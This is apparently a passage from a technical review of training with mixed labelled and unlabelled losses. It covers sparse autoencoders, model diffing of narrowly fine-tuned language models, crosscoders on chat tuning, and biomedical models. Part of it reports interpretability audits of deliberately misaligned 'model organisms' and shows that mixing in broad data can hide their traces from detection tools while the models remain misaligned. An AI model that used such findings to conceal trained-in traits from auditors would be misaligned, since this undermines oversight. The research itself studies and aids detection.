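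*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what a model loses when supervision is added. The paper trains sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. The model learns which features to link to which classes, rather than having them assigned in advance, and each feature is linked to 40 classes on average. An image's score for a class is the share of its active features linked to that class. For example, if 30 of 40 active features are linked to "Siamese cat", the score is 0.75. The labelled loss raises the correct class's score relative to the others by changing both the links and the encoder.

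In the table below, BatchTopK and the standard model are unsupervised sparse autoencoders. BatchTopK and both versions of ClasSAE limit the number of active features in the same way. Annotation agreement is the similarity between the feature-class table from the training images and one estimated from new images. The removal scores are high if deleting the features chosen for a class harms a probe for that class but not the probes for other classes.

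| Sparse autoencoder | Variance explained | Annotation agreement | Accuracy from the table | Removal score, 20 features | Removal score, 600 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.410 | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Standard | 0.899 | 0.555 | 0.760 | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE | 0.934 | 0.822 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.910 | 0.847 | 0.789 | 0.064 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.453 | 0.052 |

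Supervision raised the unexplained variance to 6.6%, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. This increase disappeared with shuffled labels, so it came from the class information rather than the added components. This is probably because the labelled loss favours features shared by the whole class, which leaves less capacity to represent differences between images of the same class.

In return, the annotations were much more reliable on new images. The gain in classification is less clear. BatchTopK's accuracy of 0.2% is probably due to the scoring rule, since its features preserve nearly all of an embedding that other methods can use to predict the class. The standard model, which never trained on labels, was slightly more accurate than the first version of ClasSAE.

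ClasSAE also had a low removal score. Deleting 20 features hardly affected a class, because the information about it was spread over many more. Stępień and colleagues regard the score as an artefact of deleting so few features, but someone who wants a short list of features to explain a class may still prefer the unsupervised model.

### Testing a named coordinate

The strongest evidence that a name can mislead comes from Yang and colleagues' ablations. They removed one loss at a time from the second stage and measured naming on questions in new wording, where chance is 0.167. For swaps, they report the best result over a range of intervention strengths.

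| Losses in the second stage | Correct slot most active | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.847 |
| Without alignment | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| Without decorrelation | 0.689 | 0.046 |
| Without the value loss | 0.172 | 0.720 |

Without the decorrelation loss, the slots still identified the right fact in about two-thirds of cases but had almost no control over the answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage. If the free features also carry the fact, the decoder can rebuild the activations from them, and training does little to give the slot a useful direction. Adding that direction to the activations then has little effect. A probe on the free features would test this explanation directly.

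Without the value loss, by contrast, naming fell almost to chance. Swaps still succeeded 72% of the time, but only at 50 times the strength that the full model needed. Naming and control are evidently separate properties, so they should be tested separately.

Good control in one task also does not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues tested questions that chain two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?". The slots identified both relations perfectly, but swaps succeeded only 7.86% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for an unsupervised sparse autoencoder. Yang and colleagues think the model gathers the answer from many positions in the text, so changing one is not enough.

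Interventions can miss leakage that a probe would find. In the linear example with zₙ = y and z_f = n + 2y, replacing z_f with a random number does not change the reconstructed label, because the decoder gets the label from zₙ. The code always passes Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's test, even though z_f explains half of the label's variance. It would therefore be a mistake to treat z_f as free of label information, for example when removing a sensitive attribute from the data.

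Researchers should therefore train one probe to predict the label from the free part of the code, and another to predict other properties from the named part among images with the same label. In a digit classifier, the second probe might be trained to predict stroke thickness from the named codes of 7s alone.

A probe on the free part can succeed even when the model works as intended, because properties can be related in the world. Yang and colleagues give the example of a person's employer and city of work. If only the employer has a slot, a free feature for the city will predict the employer better than chance. To distinguish this from a failure, the analyst can check whether the free part still predicts the employer among people who work in the same city.

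Yang and colleagues penalise association between the two parts of the code, which rules out the leaky code in the linear example because y and n + 2y have a covariance of 2. But the full definition of their penalty uses covariance, which depends on scale. An encoder could shrink the free coordinate to a hundredth of its size, cutting the squared penalty by a factor of 10,000, and the decoder could scale it back up. Using correlation would prevent this, but the free part could still leak the label nonlinearly. For example, if the label is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its square is uncorrelated with it but still reveals whether the label is 0. And where the properties are related, as with employers and cities, the penalty discourages an accurate free feature for the city.

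## Language models fine-tuned on a mixture with pretraining text

In language models, the labelled and unlabelled losses can share one formula. Next-token prediction on raw text, as in pretraining, is an unlabelled loss. During instruction tuning, the model receives a prompt x together with an answer y that a person or another model has written, and the loss is

L_lab = −(1/|y|)·Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

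where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Preheat the oven to 350°F". The unlabelled loss covers every token of it. If a trainer instead pairs the question "How hot should the oven be?" with the answer "350°F", the labelled loss covers only the answer. The gradients for "350" may be very similar, but in the second case somebody chose the answer as the right response to that prompt. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, also uses a labelled loss.

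The distinction is less clear when a researcher writes documents that all assert the same fact and trains a model on them as if they were raw text. The researcher chooses the content, but the targets still come from the documents themselves, so the loss uses no labels. Several of the experiments below train models this way.

### How pretraining text enters fine-tuning

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is an early example of mixing the two losses in a chat-style model. In its last training stage, the model learned to produce answers that a second model, trained on people's preferences, would score highly. Training on these scores alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so OpenAI added the gradient of next-token prediction on pretraining text to the same updates.

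In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) report that developers rarely mix pretraining text into supervised fine-tuning, because they expect it only to prevent forgetting. They cite Llama 3 and OLMo 2 as open models trained on specialised data near the end of pretraining, while the learning rate falls. If those data include prompts with answers, this stage mixes supervised and unsupervised losses before fine-tuning begins.

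Kotha and Liang's experiments combine instruction data with raw text. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from a target dataset such as Flan, a collection of instructions with answers. During fine-tuning, they used ordinary web text for a share of the steps. This share equals λ if all steps count equally. The best share was above zero, and fine-tuning without web text would have needed 1.87 times as much Flan data to reach the same loss on new Flan examples. The benefit shrank when the model had already seen much of the target data in pretraining. Le and colleagues' account of reconstruction as a regulariser would predict some gain of this kind, but Kotha and Liang measured only losses and task scores, so we can't tell from their results what the web text changed inside the models.

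*InstructReplay* (2026) replaces raw text with the starting model's own answers to a set of general prompts. Fine-tuning includes a penalty that grows as the new model's next-token probabilities on those answers drift from the starting model's. The penalty and its gradient are zero at the beginning, when the two models are identical, so the penalty only restrains later changes. In contrast, training a chat model on raw web text changes the model from the start, because it also adapts to web pages.

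### Reading the trace of narrow fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence on how mixing affects interpretability comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have one trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) examined 33 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. The other 13 had learned from conversations: six gave harmful advice, six played a guessing game about a hidden word, and one had learned to like cats from lists of numbers. The first group therefore trained with an unsupervised objective and the second with a supervised one, and no model trained with both during fine-tuning.

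The method is a simple form of model diffing. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer:

δⱼ = average of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

Here h is the vector of activations at token j, and j ranges over the first five tokens. If the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's by (0.8, 0.3) on one text and (0.8, −0.3) on another, the average difference is (0.8, 0). Averaging keeps the change in activations that fine-tuning makes on every text and cancels changes that vary from text to text.

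Patchscope and steering are two ways to interpret δ. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt made of words repeated after an arrow, such as "man → man", and ending with a question mark. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model's next prediction tends to name whatever the vector represents. For a cake model, the top word was "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the model. Steering adds a scaled copy of δ to the activations while the model writes. When the cat-loving model was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

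To test whether these readings help an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 that did not know the training aim. A second language model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. With the readings and up to five queries to the models, the agent reached at least grade 2 for 91% of the fine-tuned models. The best agent without the readings reached that grade for 39%, even with 50 queries. For a document-trained model, grade 2 requires only the rough topic. The agent with the readings reached grade 4 or above, which requires some of the specific facts, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

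When the team compared the base and chat versions of three models, they found no clear trace of ordinary chat tuning apart from seven Chinese phrases at one token position in Qwen3 1.7B. They could have missed some traces because they used a substitute dataset in place of the original chat data, which they did not have. Still, the contrast with narrow fine-tuning suggests that traces appear because the training data is narrow.

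### Why the trace appears in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues think that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" regardless of the input, since training includes no other text on which doing so would raise the loss.

They tested the idea by removing the trace from the fine-tuned model while leaving the rest of its activations alone:

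h̃ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. If δ points along the first coordinate, a base activation of (0.1, 2.0) and a fine-tuned activation of (0.9, 2.5) give (0.1, 2.5), which has the first coordinate of the base activation and the second of the fine-tuned one.

Replacing activations along the trace's direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the trace had helped the models predict those documents. On pretraining text, the replacement lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, where the trace had evidently made predictions worse. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on pretraining text rose slightly, but by no more than it did when the team replaced activations along other directions that the model uses.

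The rise on the fine-tuning documents is weak evidence of overfitting, because removing properly learned knowledge would have the same effect. The fall on pretraining text is stronger evidence, but "overfitting" usually means doing better on the training examples than on new examples of the same kind, and the experiment did not compare those. The results do support the claim that the models applied a narrow pattern too widely.

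### The mixing experiment

If the trace appears because training never includes other subjects, adding them should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and added up to 80,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text.

In this experiment, the model learned from both the synthetic documents and the web text by next-token prediction on whole documents, so λ was 1 throughout and only the subject matter varied. It did not mix a labelled loss with an unlabelled one, but it did test what happens when broad text accompanies narrow training. Applying the result to mixed objectives by analogy assumes that narrow prompt–answer training would respond in the same way.

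Mixing in even 4,000 samples of web text, a 1 to 0.1 ratio of fine-tuning documents to web text, greatly reduced the traces. At 1 to 1, no agent's average grade was above 2. At 1 to 2, text steered with δ was hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered text, although some relevant words remained for Qwen3 1.7B.

The models also absorbed the false facts less well. The team measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task that involved judging which of two accounts was more likely to be true. Llama 3.2 1B lost the most. At a ratio of 1 to 0.1, its traces reached the baseline, but its belief in the facts fell too. Competition for capacity does not readily explain why Llama lost more, since Gemma 3 1B is about as small and lost much less.

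In a supplementary test, the team trained models on harmful advice with and without general conversations from UltraChat, so here both parts of the mixture used a labelled loss. Mixing again weakened the traces, but the agent still did better with them than without them, and the models remained misaligned.

### Has mixing removed the change or hidden it?

These results may mean that mixing in pretraining text removes an artefact of unnatural training, since a model that holds false beliefs about cakes has no reason to represent cakes while reading about football. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed the model as much as it does without mixing, but in a form that the method cannot detect.

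A small calculation suggests how the second could happen. Suppose that a shift of 1 towards "cake" suits the cake documents best and no shift suits other text. If the model can only apply one shift b to everything, the loss at a ratio of 1 to r is

(b − 1)² + r·b²

which is lowest at b = 1/(1 + r). For r = 0.1 this is 0.91, a reduction of only 9%. Shrinking the trace would not hide it in any case, because Minder and colleagues rescale δ to a standard length before reading it. But if the model can tell the subjects apart, it can shift by 1 on cake documents and by 0 elsewhere, and both errors vanish. The sharp drop at 1 to 0.1 looks more like this second solution. An average over unrelated text would then miss a change that is fully present whenever the subject is cakes.

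The web text may also have obscured the trace. If training on C4 shifts every activation towards features of web pages, that shift becomes part of δ, and the topic makes up a smaller share of δ after rescaling. Minder and colleagues found some sign of this. In models trained on a 1 to 2 mixture, removing δ made predictions on pretraining text slightly worse instead of better, which they attribute to δ partly reflecting that text. On the fine-tuning documents, removing δ had about half its former effect. The trace was therefore weaker, but it still affected the model's predictions when little of it was readable.

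Two later papers also suggest that part of the change survives. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models assign to each possible next token, instead of their activations. At every ratio from no pretraining text up to 1 to 2, it found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method, and an agent given its results performed better. A different tool could therefore still recover some of the information that seemed to have disappeared.

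In the original experiment, the mixed models had also learned less. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. By adjusting the amount of data and the learning rate, they made most versions of a model show its quirk about equally often. They then used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

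Mixing at 1 to 1 clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. A method that reads words from the activations showed a moderate tendency towards lower scores after mixing, but many of its results were no better than noise. Unequal learning may therefore explain part of the effect that Minder and colleagues saw, but probably not all of it, because the traces in the Qwen and Gemma models fell steeply while the models' belief in the facts declined much less. The two studies also used different tools, and one tool may detect a quirk that another misses.

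A more realistic form of training made the quirks harder to detect than simple dilution did. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added examples in OLMo 2's original preference-training data, then repeated that stage. The quirk was thus part of a broad body of training from the start, much as a trait acquired in ordinary post-training would be. The oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of cases for these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the directly trained models.

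*How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined these models and found that mixing only partly removed the traces. For the cake models trained on documents, the activations scored as less natural with mixing than without it. The paper calls the procedure "chat mixing", which suggests that raw documents were combined with conversations. However, Szablewski and colleagues report that they mixed the documents with C4 and used conversational data only for the models trained on prompts and answers.

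The table sorts the experiments by the losses they combined.

| Study | Narrow data | Data mixed in | Losses | Effect on readable traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Synthetic documents | Web text | Both unlabelled | Strong reduction |
| Minder and colleagues | Conversations with harmful advice | General conversations | Both labelled | Partial reduction |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Synthetic documents | Web text | Both unlabelled | Inconsistent |
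| Szablewski and colleagues | Prompts with answers, or pairs of ranked answers | General prompts and answers | Both labelled | Inconsistent |
| Kotha and Liang | Instructions with answers | Web text | Labelled and unlabelled | Not measured |

Only one experiment in the table mixes a labelled loss with an unlabelled one, and it did not examine the models' internals. For the other experiments, both readings are probably partly right. Mixing seems to remove the spill-over into unrelated text, which was an artefact, but much of what the model learned about the topic remains. Finding no traces in unrelated text is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

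### What crosscoders find in chat tuning

Averages over unrelated text cannot reveal changes that appear only in certain contexts. A crosscoder can, because it looks for individual features. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each text it computes one list of feature strengths fⱼ, then reconstructs each model's activations from that list with a separate set of directions:

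h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ·d_base,ⱼ and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ·d_chat,ⱼ

with a constant added to each. If a feature has a long direction in the chat model and a direction of length zero in the base model, it appears to be new.

In an earlier paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that features which appear exclusive to the chat model often are not. The original crosscoder penalizes the length of every direction, which can shrink a short one to zero. For example, a feature of strength 1 might have a direction whose correct length, a, is 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the penalty is 0.4 times the length, the total loss for a direction of length d is (a − d)² + 0.4d, which is lowest at d = a − 0.2, or at zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore assigns a length of 0.8 to the chat model and 0 to the base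 model, which makes the feature look exclusive to chat even though the base model has it at 15% of its strength in the chat model.

A second error occurs when the base model represents the same concept through a different combination of features. To detect both errors, the team checked how well each supposedly new direction, once rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. In the example, the best scale is 0.15/0.8 for the base model and 1/0.8 for the chat model, and their ratio recovers the 15%.

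The study compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to be exclusive to the chat model, but most failed a check of whether they were. A version that keeps only the strongest features in each batch, with no penalty on the length of their vectors, largely avoided the problem. Its chat features were also easy to interpret. Some responded to different kinds of request that the model refuses, one to false statements by the user, and one to questions about the model's own experiences.

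To test whether these features matter, the team fed the base model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model, added selected features and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. The whole set of features closed 78% there but only 59% over full answers, so the crosscoder misses much of what chat tuning changed.

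About 40% of the chat features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers alone brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the more specific half of the features did. Formatting can therefore distort comparisons between models. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that the usual comparison of base and aligned models overstated the effective dimensionality of the change in activations by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. It recommends giving both models the same chat formatting. To isolate a direction for refusal, it also subtracts the change that appears on control prompts.

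This work, like the main experiments on narrow training, concerns models trained first on raw text and then on chat data. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a feature that chat tuning created from an older one that now responds to different inputs.

Both limits would matter in a direct test of a mixed objective. A team could fine-tune one model on prompts and answers alone and another, from the same starting point, on the same data plus web text, adjusting the training until both had learned the answers equally well. Comparing each with the starting model would show which changes the web text suppressed. The comparison would need text on the trained subject and on unrelated subjects, each with and without chat formatting, because only the second model would have learned during fine-tuning to handle text without that formatting.

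## Case studies in biology and medicine

Scientists often want a model that predicts a label, such as a disease, and also describes the measurements behind it, so they know what to study or treat next. Combining a supervised loss with a reconstruction loss seems to suit this aim. Experts can compare the resulting explanations with earlier experiments, and mistakes have real consequences. But most teams train at a single value of λ, so their results seldom show what combining the losses contributed.

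### A brain network for stress

In *Estimating a brain network predictive of stress and genotype with supervised autoencoders*, Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2023) looked for a network of brain regions that researchers could stimulate to reduce stress. They used recordings of electrical activity in 11 brain regions from 26 mice, 12 of which carried Clock-Δ19, a mutation used to model bipolar disorder. Each mouse was recorded in its home cage, in an open field and hanging by its tail. The team turned each second of recording into 3,696 numbers. These give, at each frequency from 1 to 56 Hz, the strength of the activity in each region and the coherence of each pair of regions (how closely their signals move together). The two labels were genotype and stress, defined as any time outside the home cage.

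A factor model describes each second of the recording as a sum of a few patterns, which neuroscientists call networks. Each network has fixed loadings, which measure how strongly it involves each of the 3,696 features, and an activity level that changes from second to second. A joint factor model fits the activity levels to both the recording and the label.

This causes trouble when the label is missing. Suppose there is one activity level, s, and it has to approximate both a measurement x and a label y, with squared error. The best value is

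s = λx + (1 − λ)y

With λ = 0.1, x = 0 and y = 1, s is 0.9. The model appears to predict the label well only because the label helped to set s. For a new recording without a label, s equals x, which is 0. Talbot and colleagues call this factor dragging and measure it as the average difference between s with the label and s without it, which is 0.9 here. Giving the label less weight reduces the dragging, but then the thousands of features outweigh the single label, which has almost no effect on the model. Talbot and colleagues estimate that balancing the two requires a reconstruction weight λ of about 1/3,000.

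A supervised autoencoder computes s from the recording alone, in both training and testing. The label influences s only by changing the encoder's weights. If the recording contains no information about the label, the labelled loss stays high during training, where the researcher can see it. For linear models with squared error, Talbot and colleagues derived the exact difference: the joint model is fitted to explain all the variation in the labels, while the supervised autoencoder is fitted to explain only the part that a linear function of the recording can predict. This protection disappears if there are as many features as training examples, because a linear function can then usually fit any labels.

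One test used synthetic data with ten factors, of which only the one with the least variance affected the label. Each model could use only five factors. The joint model predicted the training labels better than the true model could, but was no better than chance on new data. The supervised autoencoder matched ordinary logistic regression. Its loadings had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for the joint model and 0.64 for random loadings. Because the true loadings are known, this is the paper's strongest evidence that the explanation can be correct.

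The next table gives results for the mice. "Reconstruction first" means training the factor model without labels and then fitting a classifier. The prediction scores are areas under the ROC curve, where chance is 0.5. The reconstruction errors come from the stress models, and predicting the average recording every time would give an error of 0.09.

| Model | Stress, best network | Stress, all networks | Genotype, best network | Genotype, all networks | Reconstruction error |
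|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction first, 10 networks | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.043 |
| Reconstruction first, 25 networks | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.033 |
| Joint factor model | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Supervised autoencoder (λ = 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.051 |

For stress, the supervised autoencoder put the predictive information into one network with a modest loss in reconstruction quality. The genotype result is much weaker. The model with 25 networks came within the margin of error, and since a mouse's genotype never changes, thousands of seconds of recording provide only 26 independent labels. The table also includes no model trained on the mouse labels alone, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction helped prediction.

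### Checking the stress network

The network that Talbot and colleagues found was less active under stress. It involved activity at 1 to 4 Hz in the prefrontal cortex, thalamus, amygdala and ventral tegmental area, and coherence between these regions. As a check, they cite the 2017 study that supplied the recordings, in which mice spent less time hanging motionless after researchers stimulated the thalamus in time with prefrontal waves of 3 to 7 Hz. Both regions are in the network, but the frequency ranges barely overlap, and the team knew the result in advance. They also cite two papers from 2022 as evidence that the method has since guided a new stimulation protocol, which would be a better test because the model's prediction came first.

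*Supervised Autoencoders Learn Robust Joint Factor Models of Neural Activity* (Talbot, Dunson and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, applied the same idea to the same mice with a different factor model and 25 networks. It predicted stress with the same score of 0.94, and its predictive network was also less active under stress. But this network centred on activity at 50 Hz in the amygdala and nucleus accumbens. Someone deciding where and how to stimulate would therefore choose differently depending on which model they used, and the models' accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Both could be partly right if stress changes many signals at once. A mouse hanging by its tail also moves differently from one in its cage, so either network might track movement instead of stress.

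Talbot and colleagues noticed that the predictive network's loadings can shrink to nothing during training. The model then predicts from one factor and reconstructs from the others, a problem similar to leakage in divided codes. They prevented this by giving every network loadings of the same norm. However, the encoder could still make the network's activity level tiny and the head could scale it back up, although a penalty on the head's weights discourages this. Removing the stress network and measuring how much the reconstruction worsens would show whether the network contributes to it.

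### Gene expression with and without learned features

Gene expression data pose a similar problem, with thousands of measurements and few labels. Smith, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction*, asked whether features learned from a large public collection would help predict traits such as a tumour's grade. They trained principal component analysis and two kinds of autoencoder on about 37,000 unlabelled samples, and each method compressed a sample into a code of 512 numbers. On average, classifiers did worse with these codes than with the original gene measurements. Smith and colleagues suggest that the codes may have dropped small but predictive differences in gene expression.

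The team therefore added labels by connecting a linear autoencoder's code to 14 logistic classifiers, each for a different task on the stage or grade of a cancer. They trained the model at λ = 1, 0.9 and 0, which makes this one of the few comparisons across λ on scientific data. They used half of each task's labelled samples in training the encoder and the other half to test the codes. The learned features raised the median score on these tasks slightly over using no learned features, but brought no improvement on tasks that were not used to train the encoder.

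Even the slight gain is doubtful, because the learned features had an advantage. For each encoder, Smith and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weight penalties and kept the one with the lowest error on the held-out halves, the same samples used in the comparison. A linear encoder followed by logistic regression is a restricted logistic regression on the genes, so with that classifier the codes could reduce overfitting but not reveal a new kind of pattern. A nonlinear encoder, or a λ other than 0.9, might have done better.

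The paper's biological explanation comes from the model without learned features, and Smith and colleagues did not interpret the codes of the mixed model. They ranked the genes by their coefficients in the logistic regressions and found that many of the top genes for tumour stage relate to the epithelial-to-mesenchymal transition, a change that makes tumours more likely to spread. This fits what biologists know about cancer stages. But Smith and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking, because no gene stood out clearly and the spread of coefficients looked like what the penalty on large weights would produce anyway.

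### A code that doubles as a diagnosis

Gille, Guyard and Barlaud (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Using a Supervised Autoencoder for Biomedical Applications*, designed their autoencoder to be interpretable. Its latent code has one number per class, so a model that separates patients from healthy people compresses each sample into two numbers, which are also the class scores. The losses are cross-entropy on the label and a reconstruction error less sensitive to outliers than squared error. The model trains only on labelled samples and then classifies the unlabelled ones, although the title calls this semi-supervised.

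To select features, the method trains the network once and shrinks its weights until those for many input features reach zero. It then removes those features, resets the remaining weights to their initial values, and trains the network again.

The autoencoder was 82.6% accurate on urine samples from 469 people with lung cancer and 536 without, described by 2,944 features. A plain network with the same layers as the encoder was 78.2% accurate. On lung cells described by 14,369 genes, the figures were 96.7% and 95.6%. The gap was far wider on synthetic data in which only 8 of 10,000 features mattered (96.0% and 67.5%). The plain network appears to lack both the decoder and the feature selection, and selection is the more likely reason for a gain when nearly all the features are noise. Gille and colleagues did not vary the reconstruction weight, and no expert checked the selected features.

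They suggest that a patient's position in a plot of the two scores could help a doctor, but the class probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The model can therefore use their sum to store other details, as it can with the named part of a divided code. As a result, two patients can be far apart in the plot and have the same predicted diagnosis.

### Shortcuts in a representation of X-rays

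Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for irrelevant reasons. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in representations that other people build classifiers on (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). The journal version is titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

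The medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues count training on captions as unsupervised, but λ is 0 in the convention used here. They froze the encoder and trained a classifier on its codes to detect COVID-19. All the COVID-19 images came from a collection on GitHub. Of the 2,720 negative training images, 2,552 came from an older collection at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and only 168 from GitHub. Labeling every GitHub image as COVID-19 and every NIH image as negative would have been correct for 94% of the training set.

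The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it mislabeled 10 of the 25 healthy cases there (40%) as COVID-19. With so few images, the true rate of such errors is uncertain, but the classifier clearly did worse on the GitHub images.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which explains why two images have similar codes by dividing the inner product of the codes among pairs of patches, one from each image. In two example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, most of the similarity came from text printed on both images.

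A classifier can inherit such a shortcut from a frozen code. Suppose the code has one coordinate for printed text and one for signs of disease in the lungs. COVID-19 images have the code (3, 1), and NIH images without text have (0, 0). A linear classifier that must score them 1 and 0 with the smallest possible weights will use 0.3 for text and 0.1 for the lungs. A healthy patient's GitHub image with text, (3, 0), then scores 0.9 and is classified as COVID-19. If the encoder had given text a tenth of that strength, the COVID-19 code would be (0.3, 1), and the same procedure would score the healthy image about 0.08. The lung coordinate separates the classes perfectly in both cases, but the classifier relies more on text when text is more prominent in the code.

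The X-ray case doesn't prove that the encoder caused the problem, because an image's source also predicted the disease in the labelled data. A classifier trained from scratch might have learned the same shortcut, and the paper reports no such control for the X-rays. A test on ordinary photographs is more convincing. The accuracy of a classifier for types of truck, built on CLIP, fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the team inserted a logo into every image. It returned to 85.0%, with the logo still present, after they removed the internal feature maps that respond most to text. The accuracy of a classifier for types of fish, built on SimCLR, which trains without any labels, fell from 82.2% to 78.6% when the test contained only pictures with people. An ordinary supervised network lost 2.0 points on the same test, so labels reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

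Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training method than to the data. Text in an image helps CLIP match the image with its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph helps SimCLR match two crops of it. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also learned from different images.

None of these experiments used joint training, so its effect can only be inferred. If text on the X-rays predicts the label in the labelled data, both losses favour an encoder that represents the text, and joint training could strengthen the shortcut. Adding labelled X-rays of healthy people that also contain text would reduce the head's reliance on the text, but an unlabelled loss that benefits from text would keep it in the code. Attribution for the class score would then show no reliance on the text, but another classifier built on the same code could still use the shortcut.

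### Large biological models

Nucleotide Transformer v3, a model of DNA, combines unsupervised and supervised losses in stages. It first learns to fill in hidden letters in DNA sequences. It then continues this task while also learning to predict laboratory measurements along the genome, called tracks. The mixed training therefore starts from an encoder trained without labels.

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, is trained with both labelled and unlabelled losses from the start. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence and an alignment of related sequences. The labelled losses compare the prediction with structures from laboratory experiments. The unlabelled loss, which trains the network to recover hidden entries of the alignment, has a weight of 2. The main structure losses have a combined weight of about 1.3, so λ is about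 0.6. The true share of the unlabelled losses is higher, because an earlier version of the network produced the target structures for some proteins as pseudo-labels.

The two tasks should help each other because when two positions in a protein touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other. A network that learns these pairs can use them both to predict a masked entry and to place the two positions close together. Jumper and colleagues trained a version without the masked task, but they compared the accuracy of the structures, not the networks' representations.

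"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" froze the full model and trained a separate structure predictor on each of its 48 main blocks. For some proteins, a good structure appeared within the first few blocks, while for harder ones the network rearranged the structure over many blocks. These predictors are probes of a model trained both to predict structure and to recover masked entries in its input alignment. Repeating the experiment on the version trained without the masked task would show whether that task changes where in the network the structure first appears.
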